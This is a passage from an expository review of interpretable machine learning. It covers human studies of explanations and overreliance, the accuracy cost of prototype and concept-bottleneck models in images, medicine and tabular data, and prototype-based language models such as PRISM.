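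Other kinds of information can have the same effect. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) studied 28 healthcare professionals making breast cancer decisions. High confidence scores from the AI increased their trust but led to overreliance and less accurate diagnoses.

Even a fully readable model may not help people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others did not, and the model used either two or eight features of each apartment. Its predictions were the same in every version, so only the presentation could affect the results.

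People who saw the two-feature formula were best at simulating the model, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. The model overvalued two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. People who saw a formula were less likely to correct these prices than people who did not, apparently because the extra detail distracted them from the odd layout.

### Designs that reduce overreliance

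Two changes helped in the apartment experiments. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model's, those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Both changes direct attention to the apartment itself, and neither requires a different model.

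In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed people the nearest image from each of the model's five most probable species, instead of five images from the predicted species. In a study with 60 users, people rejected 49 per cent of wrong labels, up from 22 per cent, but accepted 80 per cent of correct ones, down from 91 per cent.

Half of the labels in this study were wrong, and people's accuracy in judging them rose from 54.6 per cent with the usual neighbours to 64.6 per cent with the new ones. In normal use, the classifier is right about 88.6 per cent of the time. If people behaved the same way there, they would judge about 83 per cent of labels correctly with the usual neighbours and 76 per cent with the new ones, both worse than if they accepted every label. The new neighbours would lead to better judgements than the usual ones only if more than about 29 per cent of labels were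 wrong, so they suit difficult cases that a model passes on to a person.

The 2022 study of matched patches tested letting the classifier decide the cases it was confident about and having people decide the rest. On average, this was more accurate than the classifier alone by 2.1 points on everyday objects, but by only 0.02 points on birds. The gain on everyday objects was about 2.5 points for both CHM-Corr and the standard network, which gave no explanations, so most of the benefit there seems to have come from dividing the cases between people and the classifier.

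### Clinicians

Studies of these explanations with professionals are rare and small. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists who saw explanations based on features of the individual image were more accurate than those who saw prototype-based ones. The radiologists were largely unaware that the type of explanation had influenced them.

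In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave a concept bottleneck model to 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant classified ten skin images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the images, and the participants were right 78.3 per cent of the time. All the participants saw the concept scores, so the study cannot show whether the scores helped.

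Seven of the 12 participants changed at least one concept score. They were right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the five who changed nothing. On images where participants edited a score, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 81.8 per cent on other images. Furby and colleagues think editing helped people to trust the model about as much as it deserved, but people may have edited the scores because they already doubted the diagnosis.

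### Real and simulated corrections

Correcting concepts in simulation usually improves predictions, as Koh and colleagues found for most of their models. Recent papers still use such simulations. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), raising the scores of all concepts labelled as present increased accuracy on ImageNet from 81.7 to 87.1 per cent. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports gains of 12 to 14 points on difficult classes from adding one concept typical of the correct class. A real user would have to know the correct class to choose that concept, and would then have little need for the model.

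*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with real users. The 705 participants classified either emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or photographs as one of two sparrow species. The models used only six concepts each, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and were right on 80 per cent of the items shown. The table gives the participants' accuracy in per cent.

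| What participants saw | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76 | 73 |
| Model's label | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and concepts they could edit | 83 | 83 |

Overall, adding concepts to the label made no statistically significant difference. But when the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the label.

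About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy on birds was 86 per cent, significantly higher than the 79 per cent for the label alone. The people who edited may have been more careful participants, although leaving out non-editors made no difference on emails.

Like simulated users, real users were more likely to change wrong concept scores than correct ones. They changed 33 per cent of wrong bird scores and 5 per cent of correct ones. For emails, where the concepts are more subjective, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent. A simulated expert never changes a correct score. Each participant saw 60 scores. If 12 of these were wrong, users would make about four repairs and two new errors on birds, but three repairs and four new errors on emails. This may be why decisions with edits were more accurate than those without on birds (88 against 79 per cent)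 but not on emails (82 against 83 per cent).

Correcting a model's concept scores may not improve its predictions. In the dermatology study, edits generally made the concept scores more accurate but not the diagnoses, and only 14 of 93 edits changed the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weights concepts differently than clinicians do.

People also edit concepts to see what will happen, and simulations leave out these edits. Furby and colleagues classed nearly half of the dermatology edits as this kind of exploration. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the total value of the player's cards. Edits tended to improve the advice of a model that often misread the cards, but they made an accurate model's advice worse, because most of those edits were experiments.

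## How much accuracy do these designs cost in images, medicine and tabular data?

An explanation that helps people only some of the time is harder to justify if the model also makes more mistakes. Many researchers expect a model that must decide through human-readable parts to be less accurate, because it has fewer ways to fit the data than an unrestricted model. Debot and Marra consider some loss of accuracy inevitable in concept bottlenecks, because people can rarely list every concept a task needs.

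Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Rudin's argument is strongest for tabular data, where each column means something, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. Rudin argues that once analysts have prepared such data carefully, short lists of rules often predict about as well as deep networks. The paper also points out that a graph of the supposed trade-off, published by the US defence research agency DARPA, has no units on its axes and isn't based on data.

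### The Rashomon-set argument

Rudin's reason for expecting accurate simple models is the Rashomon set, the collection of models that predict almost as well as the best one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it for a family of models, a measure of error L and a tolerance ε:

Rashomon set = all models *f* in the family with L(f) ≤ L(best model) + ε

If the best model misclassifies 30 per cent of people and ε is 2 points, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 32 per cent. Limited data often cannot show which of these models is best, so the set may be large and varied. Rudin argues that a large set probably includes at least one model that a person can understand.

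*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that accurate simple models exist, but only under certain assumptions. The main one, which *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates, is that every complex model has a simple one close to it. For example, if distance is the share of people for whom two models' predictions differ, every complex model might have a rule list within 1 per cent. A ball of that radius around any complex model would then contain a rule list. If four such balls fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, the set has at least four different accurate rule lists. If the nearest rule list differed on 20 per cent of people, the balls would have to be much larger and might not fit.

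The argument depends mostly on this assumption. A few rules about age and past arrests may be nearly as accurate as a complicated formula that uses the same columns, but a short list of rules about individual pixels is unlikely to come close to the accuracy of a network that recognises birds. As a rough check, *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests running many kinds of algorithm on the same data, since similar scores tend to go with a large Rashomon set.

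Saralajew and colleagues classified handwritten digits with small models that compared raw pixels directly with learned centres, without a backbone. Accuracy ranged from 77.3 to 95.9 per cent, depending on how the models measured distance and combined the evidence. One unconstrained model reached 92.2 per cent, and a version with a readable last layer reached 87.4 per cent.

Even where an accurate simple model exists, someone still has to find it, and Rudin acknowledges that the search can be computationally hard.

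### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main example is the prediction of reoffending. COMPAS, the proprietary score that US courts use, takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with this list:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three past offences, predict an arrest.
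- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule must correct at least one training case in 100 to be worth adding. CORELS uses theorems to discard most possible lists without trying them, and found the best one in under a minute. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar false positive and false negative rates.

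The short list uses fewer entries, so typing errors are less likely to affect it, an advantage that would not show up in a test on clean data. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three entries. The list is also easy to challenge, because anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record.

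However, the comparison with COMPAS is not evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Matching its accuracy with an interpretable model shows that courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy. To support the wider claim about machine learning, Rudin cites other studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well for many types of crime.

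In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that here too, interpretable models did just as well as black boxes. One that Rudin helped build won a prize. It was an additive model, which adds up separate contributions from different factors.

Readable models can even end up more accurate, because people use them to find faults in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance on a fixed dataset by at most 1 per cent, but interpreting the results and then correcting the data improved it significantly.

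### Matched comparisons on images

Photographs don't come with meaningful features the way tables do, so a network has to learn its own. The fairest way to measure how much a readable layer reduces accuracy is to compare the model with a matched baseline, a standard network with the same backbone, data and training.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) adds a prototype layer to trained networks without changing the backbone. The method groups the backbone's patch vectors into clusters and uses the centre of each as a prototype, typically with about ten times as many prototypes as classes. It then scores a new image much as PIP-Net does. The paper compares the method with several older models, including InfoDisent (2024), which also leaves the backbone unchanged.

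The table gives accuracy in per cent. Results from before 2025 are included for historical context. The last four rows are concept-bottleneck models, and the others are prototype models.

| Model | Data | Backbone | Standard | Interpretable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, 2023 (history) | Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4 | 84.3 | −4.1 |
| PIP-Net, 2023 (history) | Cars | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.4 | 88.2 | −4.2 |
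| ProtoViT, 2024 (history) | Birds | DeiT-Small | 86.9 | 85.4 | −1.5 |
| ProtoViT, 2024 (history) | Cars | DeiT-Small | 89.9 | 91.8 | +1.9 |
| ProtoQuant, 2026 | Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4 | 87.6 | −0.8 |
| ProtoQuant, 2026 | Cars | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.4 | 92.6 | +0.2 |
| OPAL, 2026 | Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2 | 85.6 | +1.4 |
| OPAL, 2026 | Cars | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.8 | 90.3 | +2.5 |
| InfoDisent, 2024 (history) | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 67.8 | −13.1 |
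| ProtoQuant, 2026 | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 77.9 | −3.0 |
| ProtoQuant, 2026 | ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1 | 82.9 | −1.3 |
| ProtoQuant, 2026 | ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 80.7 | 80.1 | −0.6 |
| Label-free bottleneck, 2023 (history) | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 72.0 | −4.1 |
| Bottleneck trained by imitation, 2026 | ImageNet, 100 classes | Stronger of two tested | 96.6 | 96.1 | −0.5 |
| Converted bottleneck, 2022 (history) | CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 70.1 | 52.0 | −18.1 |
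| The same with a residual, 2022 (history) | CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 70.1 | 68.0 | −2.1 |

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the accuracy loss for prototype models fell from 13 points to 3 in two years, and stronger backbones reduced it further. The smallest loss is 0.6 points with ViT-B/16, but Janusz and colleagues measured it against a baseline they had modified to summarise its patches the way their own model does. Against the standard ViT-B/16, which scores 81.1%, the loss is 0.9 points.

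The table omits the original ProtoPNet because we can't be sure which backbone it used in the available comparison. *OPAL* reports its accuracy as 5.0 points below a standard ConvNeXt-Tiny on birds and 1.7 points below on cars. But *OPAL* also compares ProtoPool's 85.5 per cent on birds with ConvNeXt-Tiny, while Janusz and colleagues list the same figure under ResNet-50, so some of these gaps may come from differences in backbone.

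The best current prototype models do about as well on birds as the strongest baseline in the table. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) reports 88.4 per cent on birds and 92.0 on cars. Saralajew and colleagues reached 87.8 and 93.0 with ConvNeXt-Tiny. These results come from separate experiments, so differences of a percentage point or less mean little.

### What hides or exaggerates the cost

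A weak baseline can make a loss in accuracy look like a gain. OPAL matched or beat the standard network in 39 of 45 comparisons, and averaged 2.9 points higher across all 45. But its standard networks scored lower on birds than the same networks did in experiments by Janusz and colleagues: 84.2 against 88.4 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, and 72.6 against 84.5 for ResNet-50. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, OPAL scored 85.6, which is 1.4 points above its own baseline but 2.8 points below the one from Janusz and colleagues. In the OPAL experiments, two larger ConvNeXt networks also did worse on birds than the smallest one, which suggests that the shared training settings did not suit the larger networks.

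*OPAL* also contains a better test of how its readable parts, the steps that tie each prototype to one place in the image, affect accuracy. The method also gives each class a fixed direction in the hidden space, at right angles to all the others, which helps a network whether or not anyone can read it. With the fixed directions but without the readable parts, the network averaged 90.1 per cent over five datasets, compared with 90.3 for the full model and 88.8 for the plain baseline. Most of the gain therefore came from the fixed directions, and adding the readable parts did not reduce accuracy on average.

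A newer backbone can hide the accuracy lost to the prototype layer when a paper compares its model only with older prototype networks. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-Tiny raised ProtoQuant's accuracy on birds by 5.1 points, more than the prototype layer lowered it with either backbone. Combining several models has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues added the logits of several ProtoPNets, which improves accuracy but gives the user several sets of prototypes to check. A fair baseline would combine the same number of standard networks.

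Reported accuracy also depends on how the test images are prepared and used. Some experiments crop each photograph to the bird using hand-drawn boxes, which removes distracting background that a deployed model would have to handle. Others use the same images to choose the best version of a model and to report its accuracy, which inflates the result.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* avoided the second problem by choosing settings on separate images. Even with cropped photographs, ProtoPNet scored 70.2 per cent on birds, ProtoPool 67.3 and PIP-Net 74.0. In the comparison by Janusz and colleagues, PIP-Net scored 82.0 with the same backbone. The separate images are not the only cause of the lower score, because the evaluation also gave PIP-Net a coarser grid of patches, and its authors expected their set-up to lower accuracy.

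The headline accuracy may also come from a model whose explanations are too long to read. A ProtoQuant model for birds scored 87.8 per cent with all its prototypes, 0.6 points below the standard network. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten most important prototypes for each class, accuracy fell to 67.2 per cent. Further training raised it to 86.1 per cent, so the version that a person could realistically check scored 2.3 points below the standard network.

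Restricting the kind of evidence a model uses can reduce accuracy far more. The model from Saralajew and colleagues counts both the presence and absence of a part as evidence. When they allowed only presence, accuracy on birds fell from 87.8 to 28.6 per cent. PIP-Net also uses only presence but reaches 84.3 per cent, because its weights have no upper limit. The loss therefore came from combining presence-only evidence with a limit on the weights.

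### Two reasons a concept bottleneck loses accuracy

Adding a residual to the converted bottleneck in the table recovered 16 of the 18 points of accuracy it had lost on CIFAR-100, so most of the loss came from information missing from the concept list. Concept lists can be nearly complete, as in the knee X-rays of Koh and colleagues, where the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

A simple last layer can lose accuracy even when the concepts contain all the information the task needs, as in the digit-adding task that Debot and Marra used. Models with a linear last layer were accurate only if they relied on the side channel, which lets information bypass the concepts, and those that didn't rely on it were very inaccurate. Models with a small neural network as the last layer could be accurate without the side channel, but it is hard to follow how they combine the concepts.

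One of the models, the Concept Memory Reasoner, learns a set of logic rules and picks one for each input. At first it did no better than the linear models. After Debot and Marra changed how it learned its rules, it was almost perfectly accurate and hardly used the side channel. However, the task was adding digits, which follows exact rules that most recognition tasks lack.

### Medical systems

*Proto-Caps* (Gallée et al., 2025) combines concepts with prototypes to judge lung nodules, small growths visible on CT scans. Radiologists had rated each nodule in a public dataset from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to be cancer, and had scored eight visual features, such as roundness and edge sharpness. For each feature, the network computes a short vector and replaces it with the nearest prototype, which it illustrates with a real nodule. It then predicts the cancer rating from the eight prototypes.

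Proto-Caps was 93.1 per cent accurate, compared with 77.0 to 92.3 per cent for three standard models. Gallée et al. took the standard models' figures from other papers, so they are not matched baselines. The measure is also lenient. It counts a prediction as right if it is within one point of the radiologists' rating, so a model that always answered 3 would be right about every nodule rated 2, 3 or 4.

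The same network trained without labels for the eight features is a closer comparison. It scored 92.4, so tying the decision to named features did not lower accuracy. Adding unlabelled vectors, which act as a side channel, made the predictions worse. On a large set of chest X-rays, Proto-Caps scored 87.4 at separating normal from abnormal images, and a published standard model scored 87.9. On this scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

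Six radiologists then used Proto-Caps to diagnose nodules from the same dataset. Its explanations made them more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Gallée et al. therefore suggest using the model mainly in development and testing. They would limit its clinical use to warning a radiologist when its prediction suggests a missed cancer.

*Part-Prototypes Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) reviews 25 earlier systems. One of them, IAIA-BL, is a version of ProtoPNet for mammograms that Barnett and colleagues trained with detailed expert markings. On a private dataset, it scored 0.95 at classifying the edges of a mass and 0.84 at predicting whether the mass was malignant, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It matched or outperformed both ProtoPNet and a standard network. In another study, ProtoPNet reached only 68.5 per cent accuracy on a public set of mammograms.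 The two studies used different data and measures, so comparing them does not show how much the markings helped.

ProtoPNet detected Alzheimer's disease from brain scans with 87.2 and 91.0 per cent accuracy on two datasets, about the same as or slightly lower than standard networks. The results for all 25 systems in the review come from stored images, which is weaker evidence than a trial with patients.

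Accuracy on stored images can come from a shortcut. Rudin describes a network that used the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which identified the type of machine. She believes an interpretable model would have revealed this. That is doubtful for prototype networks, since ProtoPNet's explanations did not reveal the compression marks in the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues.

### Which data make interpretability cheap

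These designs lose almost no accuracy when the features people can read contain nearly everything the answer depends on. In criminal records and credit files, people have already chosen columns that matter, and the remaining variation in outcomes is mostly chance, which no model can predict. In the knee and lung datasets, radiologists provided both the features and the answer. A model that reproduces their rating from their own criteria should lose little accuracy, but it has not been shown to predict which nodules turn out to be cancer. A standard network trained on biopsy results might find signs that the eight features leave out.

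These designs lose accuracy when nobody can list the relevant features in advance, as with everyday photographs of a hundred or a thousand kinds of object. Prototype networks lose less because they learn the parts themselves, so the best now come within about a percentage point of a standard network on birds, cars and ImageNet. The loss grows again when the parts must also be easy to check. Keeping ten prototypes per class lowered accuracy on birds by about two points, and the model that encodes each part of the object in isolation lost up to three.

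These losses in accuracy vary too much between tasks for anyone to assume the loss in a new one. Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

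## Can a language model predict from prototypes?

ProtoPNet's last layer has one weight for every pair of prototype and class. For bird classification, with 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, that makes 400,000 weights. A language model has to score every token in its vocabulary, usually 50,000 or more. Ley and Adebayo calculated in *PRISM* (2025) that the same kind of layer with 2,000 prototypes would need 100 million weights. With the 16,384 prototypes of their largest model, it would need more than 820 million, over half as many as the rest of the model. They tried such a layer on a small scale, and training took up to three times as long to reach the same perplexity.

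PRISM, a family of language models from Guide Labs, avoids this drawback. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has up to 1.6 billion parameters.

### Rebuilding the hidden state

PRISM keeps the backbone and output layer of a standard language model. Its prototypes are vectors with the same dimension as the backbone's last hidden state *z*, so the existing output layer can map each one to the vocabulary without separate weights for each prototype.

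For each token it predicts, the model computes the cosine between *z* and every prototype, replaces negative values with zero and keeps only the *k* highest. These are the activations *a*. It then rebuilds the hidden state from the active prototypes *p* and calls whatever is missing the residual *r*:

ẑ = a₁p₁ + … + aₖpₖ and r = z − ẑ

The output layer W is linear, so the logits split into one term per prototype plus a remainder:

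logits = Wz = a₁(Wp₁) + … + aₖ(Wpₖ) + Wr

Suppose *z* is (3, 4) and two prototypes are active, A = (4, 0) and B = (0, 4.5). Their cosines with *z* are 0.6 and 0.8. If the output layer's weights are (1, 0.5) for "help" and (0.2, 1) for "bit", the logits split as follows:

| Part | Vector | Logit for "help" | Logit for "bit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype A | (2.4, 0) | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| Prototype B | (0, 3.6) | 1.8 | 3.6 |
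| Residual | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Total | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 4.6 |

Ley and colleagues give an example from a model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In the prompt, Timmy learns that a broken thing can be fixed with "a little", and the model has to predict the next word. One active prototype stands for idioms and mainly supports "bit". Another supports practical words such as "help", "work" and "fix". A third supports "love", "care", "effort" and "creativity", and a fourth supports "help", "love" and "patience". A user can see that "help" gets most of its score from the second and fourth, and can look up training passages in which the same prototypes were active. Twelve more prototypes were active for this word, and the published figure combines them with the residual in a single column.

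### Cluster centres instead of examples

Besides the usual loss for predicting the next token, training penalises the squared length of the residual and adds two clustering losses:

R₁ loss = −(average over prototypes of the highest activation by any token in the batch)

R₂ loss = −(average over tokens in the batch of the highest activation of any prototype)

The first pulls each prototype towards a real hidden state, and the second pulls each hidden state towards a prototype. They serve the same purpose as the two distance penalties that Li and colleagues used for handwritten digits.

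These losses make the prototypes much easier to read. On TinyStories, they raised the average similarity between a prototype and its closest real hidden state from 0.18 to 0.99. Next-token loss barely changed, from 1.244 to 1.251. In a story about a birthday cake, the prototype that contributed most favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "dancer" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it.

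PRISM has no projection step, so a prototype remains the centre of a cluster rather than becoming a real training example. Ley and colleagues chose this because a single passage has only one recorded next word, while the model has to predict a range of possible ones. The passages displayed beside a prototype are its nearest neighbours, found after training. In the large models, the similarity between a prototype and the closest real state is still at least 0.94. But as with image patches, a reader cannot tell from closeness in the hidden space what the passages have in common.

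Another language model labelled one prototype in the 1.6-billion-parameter model "psychological concepts". Both training passages shown for it end in "sense of", and it makes "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership" more likely as the next word, so it may well respond more to the phrase than to psychology. Many prototypes are like this, which is unsurprising for vectors one step before the output. In the first version, Ley and Adebayo attributed about 35 per cent of the prototypes to word fragments and endings and another 20 per cent to grammar.

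### The prototypes do not restrict the output

Ley and colleagues tested how much the prediction depends on the prototypes by removing parts of the sum. In a TinyStories model with 1,024 prototypes, 16 of them active at a time, removing the residual raised the loss by 0.64, and removing the prototypes raised it by 8.08. Perplexity rose from about 3.5 to 6.6 without the residual and to about 11,000 without the prototypes, which leaves the model close to useless.

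So the prototypes account for most of the hidden state. This doesn't show that they are meaningful, because removing them did almost as much damage (7.92) in the version with the gorillas and dancers, which was trained without clustering losses. The residual also matters, especially when the explanation uses fewer prototypes. With 64 active prototypes, removing the residual did only 0.20 of damage, but the prototypes were less specific to the word being predicted. They were most specific with 8 active, when the damage from removing the residual rose to 0.95.

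A deeper problem is that adding the residual back always restores *z* exactly, as Ley and Adebayo state, so the logits are those of an ordinary output layer. In the worked example, replacing prototype B with the arbitrary vector (5, 0) changes the residual to (−2.4, 4), but the logit for "help" is still 5.0. Deleting every prototype from the finished model and sending *z* straight to the output layer would produce the same text.

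Whether PRISM's explanations are causally faithful then depends on whether the residual is held fixed when a prototype is changed. If someone switches off prototype B and keeps the residual at its old value, the logit for "help" falls by 1.8, which matches the table. Ley and colleagues run their interventions this way. If the model recomputes the residual instead, the residual makes up for the missing prototype and the logit doesn't change, which can't happen in a strict concept bottleneck because it has no residual.

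PRISM is therefore closer to post-hoc decomposition than its name suggests. It shows exactly how the last layer adds up its evidence, but the model can still use evidence that no prototype represents. PRISM differs from a sparse autoencoder fitted after training because its clustering and residual losses also train the backbone to produce hidden states that can be reconstructed from a few prototypes.

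Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, build a language model in which the input to every feed-forward layer (the layers of neurons between the attention steps) must pass through a few active features, so no other information reaches those layers. The features are fixed directions, not prototypes. Mack and colleagues estimate that at 1.3 billion parameters, training such a model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a standard model of similar ability.

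### What PRISM costs

PRISM adds far less overhead. At 1.6 billion parameters, the prototypes add 26 million, or 1.7 per cent, and training runs at 97.3 per cent of the standard model's speed.

The effect on quality depends on the training text. Ley and colleagues trained matched standard models on 10 billion tokens from each of two web collections, FineWeb-Edu and a modified version of Nemotron-CC. They measured quality by the average score on seven sets of questions, mostly on common sense and school science. Guessing would score about 36.

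| Text | Model | Training tokens | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Standard | 10 billion | 15.24 | 48.89 |
| FineWeb-Edu | PRISM | 10 billion | 15.96 | 48.95 |
| Nemotron-CC | Standard | 10 billion | 15.50 | 49.67 |
| Nemotron-CC | PRISM | 10 billion | 17.90 | 47.32 |
| Nemotron-CC | PRISM | 50 billion | 15.26 | 49.75 |

On FineWeb-Edu, PRISM and the standard model do equally well on the questions, though PRISM is slightly worse at predicting text. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM had to train on 50 billion tokens, five times as many as the standard model, to catch up with it. The standard model would presumably have improved too with that much training.

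The good result on FineWeb-Edu also does not show that the performance gap between PRISM and standard models disappears in larger models. Three smaller PRISM models scored 1.3 to 2.1 points below their baselines, but they used different settings, including 256 active prototypes per token instead of 32. The 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM model also did worse at first. The losses that Ley and Adebayo published in December 2025 correspond to a perplexity of about 17.1, compared with 15.24 for the standard model. Guide Labs then found better settings for PRISM, while the baseline's perplexity did not change.

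### Can prototypes be added later?

Ley and colleagues tested whether prototypes can be added to a finished model, which would avoid training a new one. They took a standard TinyStories model and trained a new output layer and prototypes, in some versions with a small adapter before them. The resulting models predicted as well as PRISM or slightly better. However, the average similarity between a prototype and its closest real hidden state was at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 for PRISM trained from scratch. Prototypes supplied 60 to 72 per cent of the support for the correct token, compared with 94 per cent in PRISM.

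The backbone seems to have changed. When Ley and colleagues fitted a separate sparse autoencoder to each model's last hidden state and replaced that state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.26 in PRISM and by 0.47 in the standard model. They never retrained the whole backbone of the finished model with the prototype losses, so the experiment doesn't show whether a thorough conversion could match training from scratch, which is the more interesting question for anyone who already owns a large model.

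### Correcting a model through its prototypes

To test whether the prototypes can be used to adjust the model's behaviour, Ley and colleagues froze the 1.6-billion-parameter model and learned a small correction for each of four question sets. Each correction raises or lowers the contributions of prototypes that are already active. They did the same with the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same model's hidden states.

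| Questions | PRISM alone | Corrected through prototypes | Corrected through autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.86 | 43.24 | 43.37 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.20 | 37.20 | 34.20 |
| ARC Challenge | 30.38 | 31.50 | 29.44 |
| ARC Easy | 54.88 | 61.27 | 56.58 |
| Average gain | | +2.72 | +0.32 |

More than half of the prototypes' total gain comes from ARC Easy. The comparison also favours the prototypes because they were trained with the model on 10 billion tokens, while the autoencoder was trained on 10 million. The average omits question sets with only two possible answers, where neither method helped consistently.

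The corrections are at least readable. For example, when asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb, the model chose "white light". Weakening a prototype for colours and strengthening two for electricity and heat changed the answer to "heat". Ley and colleagues could then retrieve training passages on how a filament turns current into heat.

They also used prototypes to suppress sexual content. They selected 86 of the 16,384 prototypes with a keyword search and subtracted five times their contribution from the logits at every token. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, a language model rated sexual content at 0.67 on average before the change and 0.15 after, on a scale from 0 to 2, and rated the writing about equally good. But one of the selected prototypes raises the probability of words such as "woman", "transgender" and "lesbian", so subtracting it probably also makes ordinary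 discussion of gender less likely.

### Tracing an output to training data

*Training-data attribution* asks which training examples made an output likely, for instance when a publisher suspects that a model relied on its articles. A common method estimates how the model's loss on a queried token would change if one training example had counted slightly more:

influence = g(query) · H⁻¹ g(example)

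Each *g* is a gradient, which measures how the loss on that text responds to small changes in the parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how the effects of different parameters interact. H is far too large to compute for a whole language model, so researchers approximate it, and EK-FAC is one established method.

PRISM restricts the calculation to the prototypes and treats everything else as fixed. A training token then affects the result only through the few prototypes it activated. One pass over the training data can therefore store a short record for each token, and a query needs only those records. The clustering losses also help by reducing the overlap between prototypes, so a much simpler version of H loses less accuracy.

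On a TinyStories model with 124 million parameters, this was 470 times as fast as EK-FAC, which Ley and colleagues round to about 500. Almost all of the gain comes from the stored records, since attribution through prototypes was only twice as fast without them. The fast version kept about 80 per cent of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation ranked in its top 5 per cent.

The factor of 500 depends on which implementation of EK-FAC one runs. *dattri-LLM* (2026) reports tests in which one program took 17 seconds to attribute 64 queries with EK-FAC and another took 171, with similar accuracy. Newer attribution methods for standard models also need less computation. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) estimates influence from the output layer alone, using only forward passes.

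A fast ranking is of little use if it doesn't measure what the user needs to know. PRISM's scores overlap substantially with those from EK-FAC, but EK-FAC is an approximation too. A publisher would probably want to know what the model would have written without the publisher's articles. Retraining without them could change the backbone, and therefore which prototypes become active. Ley and colleagues acknowledge this and list retraining studies as future work.

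### Replacing attention with prototypes

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model of the same name that cannot bypass its prototypes. Its prototypes differ from PRISM's in that they are learned vectors that direct the flow of information, and no loss ties them to training examples.

In place of attention, each layer of the Prototype Transformer has 32 prototypes, each with its own channel. A *write gate* compares every earlier token with the prototypes and divides it among the channels in shares that add up to 1. Each channel holds a running average of what it has received:

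channel *k* at position *i* = Σ βₖ^(i−j) · wₖ(j) · v(j) ÷ Σ βₖ^(i−j) · wₖ(j)

Both sums run over the earlier positions *j*. *v*(*j*) is the content of token *j*, *w*ₖ(*j*) is the share of it that goes to channel *k*, and βₖ is a learned number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of older tokens. A *read gate* then compares the current token with the prototypes to set how much to take from each channel.

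For example, let β be 0.5 for a channel that stores words about women. If "she" is two positions back with a share of 0.8, its weight is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If "quickly" is one position back with a share of 0.1, its weight is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. "She" then makes up 80 per cent of the channel's average.

All information that passes between positions has to go through these channels, so the prototypes do constrain the model. A user can see which words went into a channel, but the average is an unlabelled vector, and the ordinary feed-forward layers that then process it are no easier to follow than before.

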